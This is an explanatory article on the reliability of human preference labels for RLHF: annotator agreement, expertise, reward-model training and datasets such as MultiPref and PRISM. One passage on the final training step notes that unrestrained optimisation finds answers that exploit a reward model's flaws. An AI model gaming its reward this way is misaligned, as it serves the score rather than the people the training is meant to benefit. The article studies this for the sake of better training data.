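# Reliability of human preference labels: annotator expertise, disagreement, time limits and the weighting of expert judgments

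## What a preference label is and what makes it reliable

A preference label is one person's recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these labels. They use them to train the models towards the answers people chose, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the labels are called annotators, raters, labelers or crowdworkers. Some are paid per task through online marketplaces, some are specialists in a field such as medicine or programming, and some are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

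Developers ask annotators to choose between answers because picking the better of two is much easier than writing a good one. The choice can still be unreliable if the annotator doesn't know the subject, has only a few seconds, or wants something from an answer that most people don't. The label records only which answer was chosen, so deciding how far to trust it requires separate information about the annotator, the pair of answers and the working conditions.

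### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) discuss one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. The question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The annotator chose the GPT-4 answer. They may have known that Zuma left office in 2018, or they may have found the longer, more courteous reply nicer to read.

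Many interfaces also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and even-numbered scales that rule out ties. Developers often discard this information before training. For example, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

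In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The 36 pairs from one person's ranking are far from 36 independent opinions, so the number of comparisons in a dataset can overstate how much judgment went into it.

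The labels then train a reward model. The developer takes a language model, removes its output layer and adds one that produces a single number, the score of an answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score. For each label, training lowers −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice.

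| Score difference | Probability of choosing the higher-scored answer | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the middle one. If each of two people independently chooses A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1−p)². The formula therefore predicts split votes on close pairs even when nobody has made a mistake. It also gives a best-fitting score gap for any split. If 75 of 100 annotators choose A, for example, the gap should be the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1.

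A mistaken label on an easy pair has a large effect because each label shifts the score difference in proportion to 1 − P. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer already scores 2 points higher than the Zuma answer. Another label for the Ramaphosa answer widens the gap in proportion to 0.12, while a mistaken label for the Zuma answer narrows it in proportion to 0.88, about seven times as much. Correct labels on similar pairs will usually outweigh the mistake, but only if the dataset contains them.

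In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the reward model is imperfect and unrestrained training finds answers that exploit its flaws. No person checks the answers during this step. Any feature that regularly led annotators to choose an answer now raises the score, whether or not it was a good reason to choose it.

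A reward model can therefore predict preference labels accurately and still be wrong about which response is better. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' accuracy, at each score gap between two responses, with the accuracy predicted by the Bradley–Terry curve. The model they trained only on helpfulness labels followed the curve closely, and the one they trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly underconfident. This comparison is good evidence that the scores predict crowdworkers' choices, but it doesn't measure whether those choices were good.

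### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

"Reliable" can mean several things when applied to labels, and in practice labels can be reliable in one sense but not another. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Self-consistency is how often one annotator gives the same label when asked again. Accuracy is how often labels match a checked correct answer, so it can be measured only where such an answer exists. Even then, accuracy in a comparison means picking the better of two answers, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong.

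Raw agreement flatters annotators, since two people who toss coins agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who are each right on 80% of items, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two options, they agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of items in total. If the two options are correct equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36. Annotators who are right 80% of the time can therefore produce a kappa that many readers would take for a sign of poor work.

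Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If A is the correct answer on 90% of them, the same two annotators choose A 74% of the time, chance agreement rises to about 62%, and kappa falls to about 0.17, although their skill and raw agreement are unchanged. Showing the two answers in random order keeps the labels roughly balanced and avoids most of this problem.

Agreement would also be 68% if nobody ever erred and the population split 80 to 20 on a question of taste, because the arithmetic is identical. No agreement statistic computed from single labels can distinguish the two cases. Methods that estimate each annotator's error rate from disagreement, and turn it into a reliability weight (a number that sets how much a label counts in training), therefore have to assume that some of the disagreement comes from error.

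Asking an annotator the same question twice helps distinguish a minority taste from an error. Someone with a settled minority taste will repeat the choice, while someone who guesses or slips will often change it. Self-consistency also limits accuracy. If an annotator's two answers to a repeated question are independent and match a fraction s of the time, average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. A person who repeats 68% of labels can therefore be right at most 80% of the time. The answers are not independent if the annotator remembers the earlier choice, which makes their judgment look more consistent than it is. Repeat ratings are uncommon, but PRISM and the PluriHarms dataset contain some.

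Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. If two annotators always choose the more fluent answer, and that answer is the worse one on 30% of pairs, they agree with each other and with themselves every time. Their kappa is 1, but their accuracy is 70%, lower than that of the annotators with a kappa of 0.36. Voting removes errors only to the extent that annotators make different ones. A majority of three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, is right on about 90% of items, whereas a majority of three who always choose the more fluent answer is still right on 70%.

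Bai and colleagues encountered this kind of shared error. They told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking. A test item that Anthropic researchers wrote by hand suggests how such habits may affect a reward model. It pairs a question about how US presidential elections work with two answers, one admitting ignorance and the other a confident explanation containing errors. One error is a total of 270 electors, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model scored the confident explanation far higher. Bai and colleagues caution that human-written text of this kind probably lay outside the model's training data, so the example alone does not show that the annotators were at fault.

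### What the label is for

So far, a "right" label has meant a true one. That definition works for a question about who the president of South Africa is, but not for a great many other prompts. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use annotators for three different purposes and seldom make clear which one they intend.

He calls one of them extension, in which annotators apply the developers' views about how the model should respond because the developers cannot judge every pair themselves. An example is deciding whether a chatbot's tone should be excited or neutral. The right annotator is whoever best reproduces the developers' choices, and the developers can overrule a label they dislike without losing anything.

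Labels can also be evidence about facts. Whether an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so the annotator should be someone who knows about doses. A developer who overrules that person without knowing better discards information. Sometimes the fact is about people's opinions, such as whether a community would find it offensive for a chatbot to repeat a word from a popular song. The developer then needs a representative sample of the community, or someone with a good sense of its views.

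Coyne calls one purpose of collecting preference labels "authority". Annotators' judgments then count because of who the annotators are, and their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. His example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He grants that the election has a factual winner, but thinks the decision to refuse calls for democratic input. Coyne thinks a group could have this authority if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by them. Signing up for a crowdwork site does not give annotators this authority, and both conditions are demanding for a commercial labeling project.

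Which checks make sense depends on what the labels are for. If they are meant to extend the developers' own judgment, comparing them with the developers' answers is a fair test. Agreement between annotators is informative both for that purpose and for factual evidence, because the annotators are all trying to reach the same answer. If the labels are meant to show how opinion divides, disagreement is part of the finding, and a majority vote discards it. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the company, then presents the remaining labels as public opinion, has excluded some of the disagreement those labels were meant to show.

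The question "which answer is better?" usually mixes several purposes and criteria. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who reports tiredness and poor concentration. An annotator who puts accuracy first, one who wants the user to see a doctor and one who wants to spare the user anxiety may each pick a different reply, and the label doesn't record their reasons. Coyne proposes asking separate questions and recruiting annotators separately for each, though he concedes that somebody must then decide how much each answer counts.

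A small experiment supports the first half of this remedy. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, randomly divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Three annotators ranked the answers directly in one group. In the other, they scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. They agreed more on the individual qualities than on the direct rankings, and their overall preferences also agreed more when they scored the qualities first. The size of the effect is very uncertain with three annotators and one type of task, but the direction suggests that some disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

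### Two recruiting policies from 2022

Two early and influential projects took opposite views of whom to hire. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates label test items, then compared their rankings and their flags for sensitive content with the researchers' own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also gave candidates a writing test and asked which groups' sensitivities they could recognize. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, which is why Coyne classes the project as extension.

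At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They decided whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations with the model were, rather than by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that diversity and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Coyne criticizes the project's Slack channel because he thinks it let the company's opinions influence the labels, although Bai and colleagues describe it as a place to raise problems and make sure the pay was fair.

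The agreement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This comparison wasn't designed to test screening, but it provides no evidence that choosing annotators who agree with researchers yields annotators who agree more with each other. Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, on about 320 comparisons that the team suspected were unrepresentative. It cannot show that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with one another less than OpenAI's annotators did.

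Neither policy included a test of whether annotators knew the subject of a prompt. OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, so it relied on them to recognize when they didn't know enough. Most of its comparisons also came from a single annotator because of cost, so the agreement rate describes the annotators as a group and doesn't show which labels are doubtful.

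The share of wrong labels can't be worked out from the agreement rate alone. Quan gives 60% to 75% as the usual range for agreement between annotators in work from 2019 to 2023 and infers that at least 25% of such data is noise, which doesn't follow. If every disagreement came from independent errors at the same rate on all items, 75% agreement would mean that about 15% of labels were wrong, and 60% agreement about 28%. The share is lower if some of the disagreement reflects taste, and higher if annotators share a bias, which can't be detected from the agreement rate.

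Quan's own dataset of some 21,700 mostly Chinese conversations is newer and was collected more carefully, with detailed guidelines and two annotators per item, who then settled their differences by discussion. It reached 74%, near the top of the old range. Public figures from the largest developers are scarce. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

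Higher agreement may not be the right goal for a training set. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of text summarization, found that reward models trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better downstream results. A plausible reason, based on the Bradley–Terry model, is that a reward model can learn from unanimous pairs that some answers are much better than others, but it also needs pairs on which people disagreed to rank two good answers correctly.

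## MultiPref: crowdworkers and experts judge the same answers

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each, so it shows where annotators disagreed. Miranda and colleagues used it in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), a paper on dividing labeling work between people and language models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts, and that people with different levels of expertise judged each pair. The annotators marked each preference as clear or slight, judged the answers separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons.

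Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, count 189 annotators rather than 227. On either count, each person labeled around 200 pairs.

### What counted as expertise

The organizers recruited annotators through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and asked whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. They used the answers to decide who qualified and who counted as an expert. MultiPref's experts are therefore people with more formal education, but a degree is evidence of knowing a prompt's subject only if it is in that subject. A law graduate, for example, has no obvious advantage in judging an explanation of quantum mechanics.

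Overall agreement was low. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268. The preference scale runs from a clear preference for one answer, through a tie, to a clear preference for the other, and the weighting penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance on that scale. Two clear preferences for opposite answers therefore count 16 times as heavily as a clear and a slight preference for the same answer.

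This kappa pools all pairs of annotators, so it can't show whether experts agreed more with one another than with crowdworkers. Suppose experts agree with each other on 75% of answer pairs. If they also agree with crowdworkers on 75%, it makes little difference which group supplies the labels. If they agree with crowdworkers on only 60%, either the experts share some knowledge or standard that crowdworkers lack, or the crowdworkers make more random errors. Agreement among crowdworkers would help distinguish these explanations, because random errors would lower it too.

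### Sending comparisons to people or to a model

Miranda and colleagues studied which comparisons people should label and which a language model can label more cheaply. They trained reward models on many mixtures of human and language-model labels and scored each reward model on a benchmark. They fitted a statistical model to predict the benchmark score from the characteristics of the comparisons sent to people, and used it to choose promising mixtures. These mixtures produced better reward models than either human or language-model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

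The method sends a comparison to a person when a human label is likely to raise the benchmark score, but it does not test whether the person is right. It also loses information about disagreement on every comparison it sends to a model. When Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a language model with a standard judging prompt, the model picked a winner on 73.1% of the pairs that annotators agreed about and 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed about.

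This decisiveness can penalize reasonable behavior. WildBench is a benchmark that uses a language model to score chatbots' answers to real users' prompts. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts they predicted would divide people most. In the 21 cases where some chatbots complied with a request and others refused, the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In five of the six cases where a chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, the judge preferred another answer.

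### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues call a pair contested if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs are contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5.

Disagreement is more likely to appear among four annotators than between two. If each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, two annotators will disagree on 18% of pairs, but at least one of four will pick the less popular answer on 34%. Many pairs on which annotators disagree may therefore still have a clear favorite. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on only 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

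To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and sorted them into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
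| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One answer described the software in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. The percentages are approximate because the categories overlap. When three of the researchers classified new examples independently, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

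Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. Their evidence for these influences is stronger than their evidence that mistakes are rare. The error category covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who skimmed both answers or clicked the wrong button. If an annotator did either when the two answers differed greatly in length, the resulting disagreement could look like one about length.

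Subject knowledge should help annotators most when an answer contains errors. One contested prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knows some number theory could spot the error, while others would have to judge how convincing the explanation sounded. Expertise is less useful for choosing between two correct explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment, when the choice depends on how much technical detail a beginner wants.

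### How reward models score contested pairs

When developers train on majority votes, a 3–1 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority votes and others on every individual label. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and tested the reward models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

If a reward model could distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, it would usually give the contested pairs smaller score gaps. The researchers' test amounts to drawing one strongly contested pair and one agreed pair at random and checking which has the smaller gap. Guessing would identify the contested pair 50% of the time. On MultiPref, the contested pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time with the reward model trained on majority votes and 44% with the one trained on individual labels. For two much larger reward models,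 from Skywork and NVIDIA, the figures were 49% and 40%.

The average gaps vary more than these results might suggest. A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's majority scores gave the two answers in a pair scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. The average gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, though it should have been especially small for those pairs.

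Training on individual labels did not solve the problem. Although the Bradley–Terry formula assigns small reward gaps to split votes, the reward model became less confident about everything. The average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed about, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

Even if a reward model is perfectly trained, when it gives each answer a single score, a gap of zero between two scores can mean that everyone thinks the answers are equally good or that half the annotators strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict an average and a spread for each answer's score. Suppose answer A's average is 1 point higher than B's, and differences of less than half a point count as ties. If the difference between the scores has a standard deviation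 of 1, about 7% of annotators should prefer B, compared with about 23% if the standard deviation is 2.

This reward model identified the contested MultiPref pair 61.5% of the time and predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard version. The improvement is useful, but the model would still misclassify many pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues instead treated agreement among the same four labels as a sign of preference strength, and also obtained better reward models.

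### The item, the annotator and the question

Whether annotators agree about the same two answers can depend on who they are and how the task is worded. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and 33 graduate students in computer science. Two students judged each pair in two formats. They scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they also chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

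The students' agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but they disagreed about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' judgments were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and unrelated sets would score about 0.1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every format, and that the design of the task matters more than the item.

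The conclusion may be too strong because the students never repeated a task in the same format. The order of a student's two scores matched their direct choice on only 60% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate option. Some mismatches may come from the format, but others may come from students changing their minds or making mistakes.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also replaced the students with small language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.8. The few items the models disagreed about had an overlap of less than 0.07 with the students' ambiguous items. Disagreement between these models would therefore have been a poor guide to which comparisons needed several human opinions.

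Question wording seemed to have a large effect on agreement in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), a study of anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. Ten annotators who answered a single question about hostility reached a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked two questions, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Six new annotators reached 0.49 on a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Part of the rise may have come from the choice of annotators, since the researchers had dropped one candidate for agreeing too little with the others.

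Annotators' strictness also varied by topic. One of the six labeled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the others labeled between 18% and 33%. The same annotator labeled only 6% of comments rallying support for the AfD, a German anti-immigration party, as hostile, which was close to everyone else's rate. A single correction for this person's strictness would be too small on the first topic and unnecessary on the second.

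### When an expert changes the label

Hakimi and colleagues asked a domain expert to relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The task was to classify comments rather than choose between two answers, but it allows a direct comparison between an expert and a crowd. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where it split.

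An expert who reviewed only the split comments would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements with about a third of the work. This is a good reason to collect several crowd labels first and have experts review the comments where they differ. We can't tell whether the expert's 11 changes were corrections, because the study had no independent answer key.

On the split comments, the expert also behaved much like another crowdworker. The expert sided with the majority 72% of the time, close to the two thirds of annotators who are in the majority in any 2–1 vote. With only 39 comments, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%. Across all 120 comments, the expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers usually agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.65 versus 0.47). The gap is only approximate because the researchers calculated the two figures on different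 sets of comments.

Unanimity was reassuring here because all the annotators were proficient in German and could understand what they were judging. On a technical question, they might all make the same mistake. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time and three crowdworkers are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of the crowdworkers is right only 65% of the time, yet they can outvote the specialist three to one.

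Developers who send experts only the pairs that crowdworkers disagree on will miss mistakes that all the crowdworkers share. Also sending them a random sample of unanimous pairs would show how common those mistakes are in each subject.

### How far experts disagree

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT with an average of 6.4 years' experience. AI systems generated business proposals from patents, and the experts scored the proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

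These results are less worrying for preference labels than they first appear. A one-point change can reverse a choice between two closely matched proposals, but usually not when one is far ahead. The sample may also have been as small as eight scores, since all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%.

The study offers indirect evidence that the experts used different standards. Without any examples to learn from, the same language model predicted one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. When the researchers added each expert's own written criteria to background information about that expert, the model's accuracy fell for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring and may have described standards they hadn't used.

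In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, physicians judge whether a model's answer meets written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) divides the variation in their judgments by source. Differences between physicians account for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and neither explains the remaining 81.8%. Physicians therefore varied little in overall strictness, and replacing the strictest would barely change the results. The paper attributes most of the variation to the particular case, but the unexplained share also includes one-off mistakes.

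Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of cases, this would raise the figure to about 39%. Genuine medical ambiguity had almost no effect, multiplying the odds by 1.01, possibly because physicians can agree that an answer should acknowledge an unsettled medical question, whereas missing details lead them to imagine different patients.

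If so, adding the patient's age or medical history to a prompt could prevent some disagreements that hiring more physicians would not. The effect would be limited, since uncertainty from missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. Answer quality explains a similar share. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, though according to the paper this pattern is partly a mechanical result of the calculation.

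### Noise or information

Treating disagreement as noise is most justified when an item has a right answer that annotators can miss. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. A developer can take a majority vote, ask annotators to discuss their answers or appoint someone to decide. Keeping every label would do harm in such cases. If one annotator in four prefers an answer with a dangerous dose of a medicine, treating that choice as a legitimate perspective can raise the score the reward model gives the answer.

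Kraus and Kroll argue that developers should record and use disagreement when annotators have to draw on their own experience or beliefs, for example to identify sexist or political language. Stricter rules can raise agreement on such tasks without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers whose detailed rules for classifying television violence produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

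Many tasks fall between these extremes. For example, clear guidelines can settle most questions about what a photograph shows, but some photographs are ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll also argue that some labels on subjective tasks are less valid than others, because people still misread instructions and lose concentration. They recommend training annotators, keeping sessions short and running a small pilot to see whether clearer instructions remove the disagreement.

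Their classification applies to whole tasks, but a single preference dataset contains many kinds of items. The causes found in MultiPref and HealthBench suggest different treatments.

| What annotators disagree about | How to treat the disagreement | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact, calculation or piece of code | As noise | Ask someone who knows the subject to check it |
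| What the user meant | As a fault in the prompt | Add the missing context, or decide when the model should ask for clarification |
| Length, formatting, tone or taste | As information | Keep the individual labels and the size of the split |
| Whether to refuse a request | As information about opinion | Record the split, then set a policy openly |

The model still needs a consistent policy on refusals, and a majority of crowdworkers should decide that policy only if the project meets Coyne's conditions for giving annotators authority.

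A single comparison can also belong in several rows. For example, two answers to a health question may differ in the dose they recommend and in how gently they deliver bad news. MultiPref's separate judgments of truthfulness and helpfulness make it easier to correct a mistake about the dose while keeping the disagreement about tone.

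## PRISM and PluriHarms: how far annotators agree with themselves

Asking annotators the same question twice helps to separate settled preferences from guesses, but few datasets contain repeated questions. In their ICML paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore searched two existing datasets for people who had happened to rate the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They argue that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's labels.

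### Looking for repeated questions

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening prompt, received up to four models' answers and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. People who opened several conversations with "Hello" sometimes rated the same reply more than once.

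For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The participants rated requests rather than choosing between answers, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about preference labels. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but the final set could include two variants of one request, because a language model had written the prompts as milder and more harmful versions of existing requests.

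To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical lists. They counted two prompts as similar if they reached at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and a person's two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | At least 15 points apart | Share | Median annotator's share |
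|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

They chose a threshold of 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores. This makes it a weak test of annotators' reliability. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will be larger than one standard deviation in either direction, however consistent the annotators are.

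### Why PRISM has two very different rates

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 56.4% median as showing that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. The median almost certainly comes from the much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs used in one of the appendix's robustness checks. In that check, which uses the same similarity threshold of 0.9, 54.9% of pairs are inconsistent. The median could also exceed the overall rate if a few people with many pairs were unusually consistent, but the larger pool is a simpler explanation.

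The average gap of 23.7 points that they report for PRISM seems to come from there too. If 80% of the 683 pairs were less than 15 points apart, the other 20% would need an average gap of nearly 60 points to produce that figure. The exact repeats among them have an average gap of 35 points.

The larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM's opening prompts have up to four answers each, which makes up to 48,066 such pairs. Someone who scores one answer 80 and another 50 is expressing a preference, not contradicting themselves. Gaps of this size are normal in PRISM, where participants gave the answers they chose an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1, according to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026).

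The same problem affects the lower figure of 19.9%, but less severely. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the annotator may have noticed a real difference between the answers.

In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. By the appendix's classification, annotators rated that prompt over 15 points higher in 106 cases. So at least 106 of the 240 inconsistencies counted are differences the researchers expected.

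A stricter count gives 78 inconsistencies, or 11.6%. It consists of 47 gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and 31 cases in which an annotator rated the milder of two prompts more than 15 points higher. For example, one annotator rated a request for help interfering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and an equivalent request 0.

Annotators also rated the first reactor prompt higher on average (80 compared with 65). Either the wording swayed many people in the same direction, or the requests weren't quite equivalent. A single researcher had judged their equivalence. Two versions of a prompt about how to look for security flaws in an app had almost the same average (48 and 49), yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Averaging over many people removes this kind of inconsistency, but it wouldn't remove a shift like the one on the reactor prompts.

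### Four explanations for a changed rating

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older research about surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever stands out in the question. Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to divide labels into four types.

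| Type of response | What lies behind it | How to detect it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask an equivalent question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
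| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | Change the order of presentation and look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though not always a settled one | Check that it survives repetition and rewording, and fits the person's related answers | Use it for training |

They applied these categories to 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

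One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, since one could see the answer as balanced or as evasive. Their examples of measurement artifacts include a reply that only repeated the user's prompt and received scores of 47 and 1.

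The 44 cases can't show how common any type is, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They selected the cases for inconsistency, which left out everyone who rated an answer twice and gave it similar scores.

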